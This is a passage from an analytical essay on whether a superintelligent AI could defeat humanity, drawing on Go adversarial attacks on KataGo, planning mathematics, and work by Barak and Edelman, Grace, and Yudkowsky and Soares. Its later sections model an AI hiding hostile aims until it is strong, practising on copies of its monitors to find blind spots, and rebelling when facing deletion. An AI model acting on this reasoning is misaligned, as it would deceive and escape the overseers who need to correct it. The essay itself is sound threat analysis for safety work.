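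Hoel is almost certainly right that some problems have no far better solution, but a planner could look for a route to its goal that avoids them. P ≠ NP also gives him less support than it seems to, because it concerns how the work of finding exact solutions grows in the hardest cases as problems get larger. It leaves open how close people already are to the best plan in any particular case.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI* against two other critics, but most of its replies apply to Hoel too. The futurist Ramez Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only a mind about 1.41 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself. Nathan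 Myhrvold argued that some mathematical problems will always be too complex for computers. Gwern replies that Go is also extremely complex, and computers play it better than people do.

Gwern's main argument is that a planner rarely needs the exact best answer. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is an NP-hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. So an NP-hard problem can be enormous and still have a solution good enough for practical purposes.

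But this argument can also work against Gwern. A salesman who always drives to the nearest city he hasn't visited typically travels about 25 per cent farther than he would on the shortest trip, so even a perfect planner could save him only about a fifth of his driving. For problems like this, Hoel is right that no solution is ten times better than a crude one. Some other NP-hard problems are hard even to approximate. And the researchers knew how good their trip was only because they could calculate a minimum length for it, whereas nobody can calculate how good the best plan for a coup could be.

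Gwern would answer that a small advantage can have large effects. A delivery company that cut its costs by 1 or 2 per cent could seriously damage its rivals, because profits in that business are only a few per cent of revenue. This is true when the competitors are otherwise evenly matched, but the same saving would not rescue a company whose rival had a hundred times as much money. Hoel's lone drone is similarly outmatched.

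Gwern also notes that two planners can face the same exponential growth and perform very differently, because one has faster hardware or better-written programs. The table supports this where the work grows with the square or cube of the problem's size. Where the growth is exponential and the planner can't narrow the options, even a million times more computing power lets it plan only a few steps further ahead. But people can't search those plans exhaustively either. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots could defeat humanity with imperfect rules of thumb, as long as theirs were better than ours.

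The most persuasive of Gwern's examples is encryption, much of which depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency got round these problems in many ways. It intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in them, stole keys or obtained them by legal order, and tapped undersea cables. A superintelligence would presumably look for similar workarounds. However, the agency had submarines, courts and thousands of staff, and an AI might not have these.

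### Facts that thinking cannot supply

Programs like AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against themselves. A reader of the journalist Timothy Lee suggested that an AI could master real-world problems in a similar way, by simulating the laws of physics and practising in the simulation. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Lee agrees that this works for some simple mechanical tasks. For example, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation, and the hand then solved a real Rubik's Cube. For more complicated tasks, he argues, nobody can build an accurate simulation without a great deal of real-world data.

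Lee's main example is the driverless taxi company Waymo, which by 2021 had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When he wrote, its cars crashed much less often than human drivers but still had trouble following directions from police officers. To simulate an officer accurately, Waymo would have needed to simulate a human brain.

A government planning to invade Taiwan would have much less information. It could not stage practice invasions to check its model, and an AI could not work out from first principles where Taiwan's troops are, what secret weapons its allies have or whether American voters would support a war.

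An AI might get some of these facts more easily than Lee expects. Troop positions are stored in files that a good enough hacker could read. But no file records how soldiers will feel in a war that has not begun. Not knowing this would matter less to an attacker who only wanted to cause damage. As one of Lee's readers points out, disabling vehicles is easier than driving them through traffic.

Other facts are unknown to everyone until somebody does an experiment. The News India Times column *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence* gives the example of cancer research, which depends on experiments on living things that take years to respond. Greater intelligence might raise the share of experiments that succeed, but it can't make a patient's body respond sooner.

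A clever experimenter can save a lot of time by choosing tests well. Suppose one of 1,000 chemicals is toxic, and a test takes a month to show whether a mixture contains it. Testing the chemicals one at a time would take about 500 months on average, or more than 40 years. Testing half of them together, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, would take ten months. With more equipment, an experimenter could give each chemical a different ten-digit binary number and test ten mixtures at once, one for each digit. Each mixture would contain the chemicals whose number had a 1 in that position. After a month, the toxic mixtures would show where the toxic chemical's number had 1s, which would identify it. Even the best planner could not finish in a week, because each test takes a month.

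The same column, as printed in The Korea Times under the title *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), contrasts the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, who also tried to fly in 1903. Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs, but his aeroplane crashed into the Potomac. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which the column uses to show that intelligence needs feedback. But the Wrights also beat a better-funded rival by choosing better experiments, which is a form of planning.

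Its other example is the Manhattan Project. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4 per cent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. A superintelligence with a perfect bomb design would still need those plants, or some cheaper substitute. But the figures don't measure how much the design mattered, because the plants would have been useless without it.

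The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (October 2025), argues that a shortage of intelligence is not what holds back economic growth. People have to make things out of real materials, and designers improve them by trial and error. He also doubts that better advice would bring clean water to poor cities, since engineers already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want to pay more for water, the water authority's workers fear for their jobs, and shopkeepers don't want their streets dug up. In some cities, armed gangs make money by reselling water. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have "no way of overcoming" them.

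That conclusion is too strong, because some cities do build water systems despite such opposition. A politician finds a way to compensate the workers or turn the shopkeepers against the gangs. Bargaining and persuasion are skills, and a superintelligence would by definition be far better at them than people are, but what it could achieve would still depend on having something to offer or threaten. Fukuyama is also writing about an adviser that wants to help a city. An AI seizing power would not need the finance minister to approve its budget, though it would need some people or machines to do what it wanted.

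### The 2026 dispute over diminishing returns

In 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet suggested that people may already be close to the limit of intelligence, which he described as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" (quoted in Towell, *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*). By intelligence, he means how efficiently a system turns experience into an understanding that works in new situations. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes less and less difference once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that machines will think faster and remember more, but says people can get most of these benefits by using tools.

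Towell replies that human minds are close to optimal only for the kinds of problem that our ancestors faced. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a few at a time and will miss patterns that involve hundreds. His example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that biologists had failed to solve for decades. However, people built AlphaFold and use it as a tool, so it also illustrates Chollet's point. Which of them is right about a conflict with an AI would depend partly on whether people had tools that were as good as the AI's and that they could trust.

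The economics blogger Noah Smith takes Chollet's idea seriously and adds that even a perfect reasoner can't extract more information from data than the data contain. Given only a footprint, a brilliant detective and a competent one may well end up with the same list of suspects. But Smith thinks AI could transform the economy, because people can run as many copies as they have computers for and it can find patterns in far more data than a person can take in.

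Smith's blog has also published much of a related dispute about whether an AI that improved itself would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he warned that he could be wrong. He added in October, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, that running many copies in parallel solves problems faster but soon stops helping much with harder ones. On the other side, Smith's own summary, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cites a report by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in progress at the AI company Anthropic.

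Naam and METR disagree about how much intelligence each additional unit of research adds, which affects how soon anyone could build a far better planner. Chollet's conjecture bears more directly on whether such a planner would win, because it concerns how far reasoning can improve beyond the human level. Gwern's comparison of animal brains is a reason not to overstate the importance of diminishing returns in either case. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse without being 11 times as clever, and a person has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the last, yet humans still came to dominate the planet, though this took hundreds of thousands of years and relied heavily on knowledge passed down from earlier generations.

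Even defining diminishing returns is hard. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential", but objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps. In chess, raising a rating lead from 800 points to 1,200 multiplies the ratio of the players' expected scores by ten, which looks like a huge gain, but raises the stronger player's expected score only from 0.99 to 0.999, which looks like sharply diminishing returns.

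Small improvements in near-perfect accuracy matter most when many steps in a row have to go right. A commenter in the forum thread *why do people think intelligence will be easy* notes that people would struggle with long tasks if they recognised everyday objects with 99 per cent accuracy instead of 99.9. In a task of 100 steps with no room for error, the chance of success is almost zero at 90 per cent accuracy per step, 37 per cent at 99, 90 per cent at 99.9 and 99 per cent at 99.99. The benefit of greater accuracy starts to shrink only when success is already likely.

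### A plan with twenty steps

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 0.95 chance of success. If any failure is fatal, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. Now suppose the planner can try each step a second time, and the second attempt is independent of the first. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, so the plan succeeds with probability

$$(1 - 0.05^2)^{20} = 0.9975^{20} \approx 0.95$$

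To do as well without retries, the planner would need a success rate of 99.7 per cent on each step. One independent retry therefore helps about as much as making failures twenty times rarer.

Most real plans fall somewhere between these two cases. Let *p* be the chance that the first attempt at a step works, *d* the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole plan, and *r* the chance that a second attempt works if there is one. The probability of completing all *n* steps is

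$$P = \bigl[\,p + (1-p)(1-d)\,r\,\bigr]^n$$

The table uses *p* = 0.95 throughout.

| What happens after a failed attempt | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The plan always ends | 36% | 0.6% |
| A second attempt is always possible but works only half the time | 60% | 8% |
| The plan ends one time in five; otherwise a second attempt works 95% of the time | 79% | 30% |
| A second attempt is always possible and works 95% of the time | 95% | 78% |

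Retries work best when each attempt uses few resources, doesn't affect the others and is hard to detect. A hacker who can't get into one server can try another, and an investor can survive a bad trade if the stake was small. A second attempt helps less if the first failed because of a mistake the planner hasn't noticed. Lee mentions rocket engineers who overlook how fuel sloshes in a tank, and whose second rocket will crash too if they learn nothing from the first crash.

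A failure can also destroy the means to continue. An engineer who loses a test rocket can build another, but an AI that loses its only stolen copy of itself can't steal anything more. Sometimes the opportunity passes, as when a plan depends on a particular election. Some failures also alert an opponent. For example, an army officer who refuses to join a coup may report it, which makes every remaining step harder.

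A sensible planner would therefore put as much of the plan as possible into steps it could repeat, such as earning money and learning about its opponents. If 17 of the 20 steps allowed an independent retry and the last three did not, the plan would succeed 82 per cent of the time, and those three steps would account for more than three-quarters of the remaining risk.

Better planning can also shorten the plan. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on how intelligence affects productivity, points out that a worker who needs twice as many steps and takes twice as long on each will take four times as long to finish. Errors compound in a similar way. A planner that halved both the number of steps and the failure rate per step would raise the chance of success from 36 per cent to 78 per cent, even if any single failure ruined the plan.

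These calculations assume that the planner is about equally good at every step. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with surprising errors that few people would make. An AI that succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time at 19 steps and half the time at the twentieth would complete the plan 49 per cent of the time. If it knew of this weakness, it might find a plan that avoided that step. Hoel claims in *Bits In, Bits Out* that AI's reliability has hardly improved on many tasks, despite better benchmark scores. A system like that would be much better suited to plans that allow retries than to a single attempt at seizing power.

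### Limits that slow a planner and limits that stop it

A limit merely slows a planner if more time, computing power or attempts would eventually overcome it. For example, an AI that needs five years of experiments to develop a weapon can still develop it if it can keep working that long. If its owners will replace it after six months, it won't have time to finish the experiments and develop the weapon.

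Other limits would stop a planner no matter how much time it had. It might need information it had no way to obtain, or lose its only means of acting. But such a limit may block only one way to reach a goal. An AI that can't break a code may be able to bribe someone who has the key.

To show that a superintelligence could not win, someone would have to show that every route to its goal is blocked. Hoel asserts this about Conquer the World for an agent that starts alone with almost nothing, but he does not show it for an AI that companies and governments have already given money, computers and access to their systems. Even with a route open, the AI would have to finish before anyone stopped it. Slow experiments and repeated attempts give people more time to notice what it is doing, but the extra time helps only if they are watching and able to respond.

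## Opponents who adapt, join forces and use AI themselves

Opponents can change their behaviour once they notice a plan, whereas a slow experiment takes just as long whatever a planner does. Many plans therefore have a contested payoff, meaning one that depends on how other agents respond. For example, a tunnel under a castle wall is useful to the besieging army only until the defenders hear the digging.

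### How a trading edge disappears

Suppose a trader works out that a share selling for £100 today will sell for £101 tomorrow. Every 10,000 shares she buys push the price up by 10p. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that she pays the final price for all of them. If she buys 10,000 shares, she pays £100.10 and makes 90p on each, or £9,000. If she buys 100,000, the price reaches £101 and she makes nothing. She does best by buying 50,000 shares at £100.50, which earns her £25,000. Those shares cost about £5 million, and having £5 billion would not let her earn more from the same discovery.

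Other traders may make the same discovery or copy her. If *n* traders each buy the number of shares that is best for them given what the rest are buying, each one makes a profit, in pounds, of

$$\frac{100{,}000}{(n+1)^2}$$

| Traders who know | Shares each one buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | £100.50 | £25,000 |
| 2 | 33,333 | £100.67 | £11,111 |
| 4 | 20,000 | £100.80 | £4,000 |
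| 9 | 10,000 | £100.90 | £1,000 |

Four traders have a forecast as accurate as the first trader's, but together they make £16,000, less than she made alone, because they drive up the price for one another.

An AI could still get rich if it kept finding mistakes that everyone else missed. If it made a thousand discoveries like this one every day and had no rivals, it would earn £25 million a day. How long that lasted would depend on how quickly other traders, using their own AI systems, learned to find the same mistakes.

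In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines similar effects outside finance, in a world where people soon learn to resist much better advertisements and superb AI prosecutors face equally superb AI defence lawyers. But she points out that in a competitive task, extra skill stays useful for as long as the opponent keeps competing, because success depends on being better than the opponent. In the trading example, someone who made each discovery a day before the others would keep the whole £25,000. Competition therefore protects people from a better planner only if they can keep up with it.

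### A weak player that beats KataGo

Opponents can also look for a weakness in a much stronger player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for one in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It could see the network's output for any position, but not its inner workings. The adversary began by playing at random, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

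The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary, using 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99 per cent, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

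KataGo lost most games even with more thinking time. The second adversary won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than any person. When KataGo examined 10 million positions, which takes more than an hour per move even on a fast home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

Yet human amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats the amateurs. No set of ratings could predict all three results. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to beat every weaker opponent is assuming that such cycles don't occur in real conflicts.

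One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing on his own on a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 games out of 15. He even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

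Players had been practising and analysing games with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had found this weakness. Finding it took a machine that could practise endlessly against an opponent that never changed. An AI company could test its own systems in the same way. People fighting an escaped AI might have no current copy to practise on, and might not survive losing to it once. The AI could also look for strange weaknesses in people, but it could not practise thousands of times against an unchanging copy of a government.

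### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the ring trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its test games against a version that examined just 32 positions per move. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

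Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developers' own approach, which they had continued and extended. For the second, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program of top human strength around a vision transformer instead of the kind of neural network KataGo uses, in case the weakness came from that kind of network. The table shows how each defended program did against attackers trained to beat it.

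| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
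| KataGo after nine rounds | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. Most of the other successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to avoid, but a program trained to resist one often lost to the next.

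The defences still made KataGo harder to attack. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, notes that new attacks took more computing than those on the undefended KataGo. They also became harder for a person to carry out. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, Pelrine beat the December 2023 version when it played without looking ahead, but a person would need to play more precisely to repeat this as the program searched deeper.

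In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them once they were known. But the attackers kept winning because they always had the last turn and KataGo could not learn between games. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that updated itself while under attack might do better, and an AI in a real conflict might well be able to do so.

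The newest version they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the KataGo of 2026 still has the weakness. KataGo has since lost to a person in a more ordinary way. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July with a two-stone head start. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones. In the deciding game he played calmly for territory, without any bizarre trap. He said afterwards that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind, which is also why Stockfish plays badly without its queen. Three games are too few to show much. Even with only a 30 per cent chance of winning each game, Shin would have had about a 22 per cent chance of winning at least two. He would not claim that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

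Shin had studied KataGo for months. The commentator Park Jung-sang, a professional player, said that people would have struggled even with three stones if they had not spent ten years training with AI.

### Barak and Edelman's second hypothesis

Shin and Pelrine both used AI to prepare and then played alone. Barak and Edelman, who argue that superior foresight is worth less as plans get longer, expect people in a conflict with an AI to have AI help throughout. They think a superintelligence's real rivals would be humans who use AI tools but set the long-term strategy themselves, so the usual comparison with unaided humans is wrong.

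This depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal requires something others can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, while a long-term goal requires a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has played out, such as a plan to raise a company's value over ten years. An AI with short-term goals could still act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading shares.

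Barak and Edelman say that AI can take control from people only if two hypotheses are true. Hypothesis 1 is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone could build one. Hypothesis 2, which they doubt, is that "in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful." If it were true, a company or country that used only short-term AI would fall far behind the others. They think a takeover requires Hypothesis 2 because the AI would have to be stronger than people who have the best short-term AI of the time.

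Barak and Edelman test the idea by imagining two firms. In one, a human chief executive has AI engineers and AI advisers. An adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss, explaining that this would increase market share. The chief executive can follow the reasoning, make the decision and check the market share a few months later. The other firm has an AI chief executive, whose strategy has no short explanation and works only if the firm sticks to it, so the owners would have to follow it blindly. Barak and Edelman compare this strategy to a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies.

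They give several reasons besides the world's unpredictability to think the second firm would have little advantage. Checking an idea is usually easier than discovering it, which is why undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics even though it took people thousands of years to discover. Developers may also be able to extract useful parts from a long-term AI and use them in a short-term one. For example, AlphaZero inspired improvements to Stockfish, which then overtook programs trained the way AlphaZero was.

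Their last reason is that long tasks are hard to train AI on. If an AI receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step carries some risk of a dead end, successful attempts become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, which a company can't do with its past decisions. This argument has weakened since they published it in 2022, because AI companies now train models by trial and error on many tasks besides games.

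The argument about explanations is more convincing, at least for strategies that can be explained. If the best strategies can't be, people who insist on an explanation will miss them, and an AI with its own goals won't. So Barak and Edelman's case still depends mainly on their claim that inexplicable long-range strategies seldom work.

Hypothesis 2 may also be less necessary than they suggest. It compares a long-term AI with AI-assisted humans who use their tools well. An AI with no advantage over such people could still defeat people who used the tools badly or bought them too late.

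### Agents, tools and trust

Grace agrees that people with the latest tools are the right standard of comparison. In her example, an AI that made pictures on its own initiative would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than an artist in late 2022 who used an image generator.

Grace thinks an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal itself, could keep three advantages over a person with tools. Some of its abilities might have no equivalent tool. It could fit each part of its work to the final goal, whereas a tool does its own part without any information about that goal. It could also use its abilities more smoothly, as someone who is quick at mental arithmetic uses it far more often than someone who has to reach for a calculator. Grace concludes that this third advantage matters most in fast, brief tasks and may be small in important ones, since anybody can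 take a minute to find a calculator for a large financial decision. She does not claim that people with tools would be better than agents, but if the gap were small, people would lose control more slowly and have more chance to prevent it.

AI agents can also be hard to trust. According to Grace, an AI whose goals differ slightly from its employer's does slightly worse work, and even an AI with the right goals is a risky choice if nobody can verify those goals.

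Distrust is a good safeguard against a slightly better planner but a poor one against a far better planner. Suppose a firm is worth 100 with people in charge and 110 with an AI in charge, but would lose everything if the AI betrayed it. The owners should keep people in charge if they put the chance of betrayal above 9 per cent. If the AI would make the firm worth 300, they should hand over control unless they put that chance above 67 per cent. This calculation leaves out the harm a betrayal would do to everyone else.

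### Whether the partnership would last

Human partners no longer seem to help chess engines. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero appeared, and Barak and Edelman presume that the person would now be unnecessary. The lack of tournaments is only indirect evidence, but it's hard to see what even Carlsen could contribute to an engine rated about 800 points above him.

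A chess team whose human member simply plays the engine's moves is as strong as the engine. The person no longer influences the moves, but this does no harm in chess because the engine always plays to win for whoever is running it. But if a company or an army accepted every recommendation from its AI adviser, the AI would in effect be in charge, and it would matter a great deal whose side the AI was on.

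People might drift into this because checking takes time. If an AI makes a decision in a second and a person needs ten minutes to review it, whoever stops reviewing can act 600 times as often. Grace accepts that agents could have a substantial advantage where the strategic situation changes quickly. Even a small gain could be hard to resist. If two firms began the same size and one grew 1 per cent a month faster, it would be 3.3 times as large as the other after ten years. In that case Hypothesis 2 could come true even if AI systems were no better than people at seeing far ahead.

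Barak and Edelman reply that boards of directors would be unlikely to trust an AI blindly, since they often disagree even about how well a human chief executive is doing. But a board might never have to decide whether to trust an AI blindly. It could let the AI set prices one year and choose suppliers the next, with good results each time, until nobody left in the firm could do these jobs. Governments could slow this, for example by subsidising human involvement, as Grace suggests. But a country that did so would have to accept the cost or persuade its competitors to do the same.

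The assistants might also fail. Suppose five AI monitors each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same action about once in 100,000 times. But if they share the same blind spots, five monitors catch no more than one would. The ring trap that worked on KataGo also worked on programs that other teams had built, which gives some reason to expect shared blind spots. An AI trying to get past its monitors could practise on copies of them, as the adversary did on KataGo.

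An assistant could even side with the AI it was supposed to watch. Barak and Edelman think this is unlikely if developers trained the assistant only on short tasks. They point out that a language model trained to predict the next word could make its later predictions easy by writing "blah" over and over, since after ten "blahs" the next word is almost certainly another. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately and never rewarded a worse prediction now for making later ones easier. The argument is reasonable for systems trained this way, but they concede that training on short tasks could accidentally produce long-term goals. People would also need to know how their assistants were trained, and those who bought them from another company might not.

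### Coalitions and sabotage

Greater intelligence does not automatically bring allies. Grace lists money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness among the things that help people gain power, and an AI might start with little of any of them. Without legal rights, it could struggle to own property or sign contracts, and its wages would go to its owners. It would also be competing with whole societies. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, so we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to match it alone. But this argument applies mainly to a few AI systems slightly above human level. A million copies of a system could form their own society, and Grace suspects that AI systems would coordinate better than people do.

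A simple model shows how much allies could matter. Let *R* be the AI's resources, *k* how many times more effectively it uses them than its opponents use theirs, and *S* the opponents' total resources. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{kR}{kR + S}$$

Real conflicts may not follow this formula, but it accounts reasonably for both skill and resources. If an AI controls one of ten equally strong states and is five times as effective as each of the other nine, it has a 5/6 (83 per cent) chance of beating any one of them, but a 5/14 (36 per cent) chance against all nine together.

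The AI might prefer to fight them one at a time. If it adds each defeated state's resources to its own, its chance of winning all nine wars is 58 per cent. If it gains nothing from its victories, the chance is only 19 per cent, because it risks defeat nine times. In this model, fighting them separately helps the AI only if it gains resources from its victories.

The AI might also try to split the coalition without fighting, by offering one government a good enough deal to make it leave the others. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence is much use for manipulation, and remark that people find it hard to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. But a deal doesn't rely on talk alone, and a dog will often drop a bone if it is offered a piece of steak.

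A single rival state can matter as much as a coalition if it is willing to use sabotage. If one country is building an AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to act before the system is ready, by hacking the project, damaging its power supply or tampering with its chips. They don't need to be better planners, because a large data centre is easier to break than to build. The threat alone might persuade the country to slow down or admit inspectors, but it might also lead the country to hide the project and rush it with less testing. Sabotage works only while the system is in a few known places, since an attack on one building achieves little once copies are running in many countries.

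Deterrence might work on the AI as well. Barak and Edelman complain that most research on losing control of AI assumes an AI would be too powerful for anyone to prevent or deter its attacks, and so concentrates on giving AI systems the right goals. To prevent attacks, they suggest using short-term AI to write software with mathematical proofs that it is secure, which would also protect people against human hackers. They model deterrence on the nuclear stand-off between the United States and Russia.

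Deterrence works, however, only if the AI has something to lose. Suppose it values total control at 100, its present position at 20 and a failed rebellion at 0. It should then rebel only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If its owners are going to delete it next month, its present position is worth almost nothing to it, so even a 1 per cent chance is worth taking. People who wanted to deter an AI might therefore have to promise it something for cooperating, and it would have to believe them.

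All of this depends on people recognising the threat in time. Governments may disagree about whether an AI is dangerous, especially if it has been useful to them, and each may hope the others will oppose it instead. If the AI in the model doubles its resources every four months while the nine states spend a year debating what to do, its resources grow eightfold and its chance of beating all nine together rises from 36 to 82 per cent.

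## Why contests without fixed rules may favour the better planner

People who expect humanity to lose to a superintelligence often argue that chess understates the superintelligence's advantage, because the rules of chess fix when the game starts and which pieces each side has. In a conflict without fixed rules, a planner can wait until it has more resources, persuade people on the other side to help it, or invent new technology.

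Yudkowsky and Soares make this case in "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in the chapter's online supplement, where they respond to a series of proposed defences. They argue that people could not pull the plug, because a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem. Existing only on a computer would not limit the AI much if that computer had an internet connection. They say developers could try to keep it in a sealed "box" but won't. They also argue that enhancing human intelligence would not let people keep pace.

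An open-ended contest could help a better planner by letting it choose where and when to compete, hide its aims while it grew stronger, invent new technology, gain allies, and turn early gains into larger ones. People can do all of these things too, and they would start with nearly all of the world's resources.

### Choosing where and when to fight

Suppose 100 guards protect 20 sites, with five at each. Six attackers, each as good as a guard, are heavily outnumbered overall but have the larger force at whichever site they choose. Under Lanchester's square law, they win there with about three survivors. The attackers need to find only one site that is both weak and important, so the defenders have to be strong everywhere. A better planner would presumably be better at finding that site, and at recognising the week when the guards were short-staffed.

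But the defenders can rearrange their forces. If they leave two guards at each site to raise the alarm and keep the other 60 together as a reserve, the attackers have to finish before the reserve arrives. The defenders can also keep duplicates of anything they can't afford to lose. This helps most against an attacker that wants to rule rather than destroy, since it has to win and hold nearly every site.

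People can also try to move the contest to where the AI is weak. In *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" and call it "Hollywood logic" to expect a superintelligence to have a fatal flaw such as an inability to understand love. I agree that nobody should count on a flaw like that, but a flat "No" is too strong. KataGo was far stronger than any human Go player and still lost to an amateur who had learned one trick. The hard part for people would be finding such a trick before the conflict began.

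### Waiting and appearing harmless

A weak planner with hostile aims does best to behave well until it is strong. In his 2022 blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares this to a revolution. People who hate their government mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks on it, then rise up together when they see a real chance of winning.

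How much waiting helps depends on how well the planner can keep its secret. Suppose an AI would have a 10 per cent chance of winning if it attacked today, 20 per cent after a year, and so on up to 100 per cent after nine years. Suppose also that in each year of waiting, people have a chance *h* of discovering its aims, and that discovery means defeat. An AI that waits *t* years then succeeds with probability

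$$P(t) = (0.1 + 0.1\,t)(1-h)^t$$

| Chance of discovery each year | Best time to wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 years | 91% |
| 5% | 9 years | 63% |
| 20% | 3 or 4 years | 20% |
| 50% | No more than a year | 10% |

If people have an even chance of discovering the plan each year, the AI gains nothing by waiting. Every copy of the AI that shares the plan also has to keep it hidden. If 1,000 copies each had a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of revealing it, independently of one another, the yearly chance of discovery would be 39 per cent.

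Karnofsky doubts that one slip by an AI system would ruin its plans. He imagines scattered incidents in which people catch AI systems stealing, lying or exploiting security holes, but keep using AI because it is so profitable. He expects some warning signs before a takeover, as there are before most civil wars, but doubts that people could stop it in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to give any warning, because, they argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes. Any disaster that alerted people would come from a much less capable system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. This is plausible for a finished superintelligence. But if developers build up to one gradually, some earlier system may try to deceive them before it is good at deception, and they would learn a lot about its successors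 by catching it.

If a hostile AI never behaved badly, good behaviour would be no evidence that an AI was safe. Suppose people think there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI is hostile. If a hostile AI would certainly behave well for ten years, then ten years of good behaviour should leave that probability at 50 per cent. Even if a hostile AI had a one in three chance of behaving badly in that time, the probability should fall only to 40 per cent. So people would need better evidence, perhaps from inspecting the AI's goals directly.

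### Inventing moves the opponent doesn't know about

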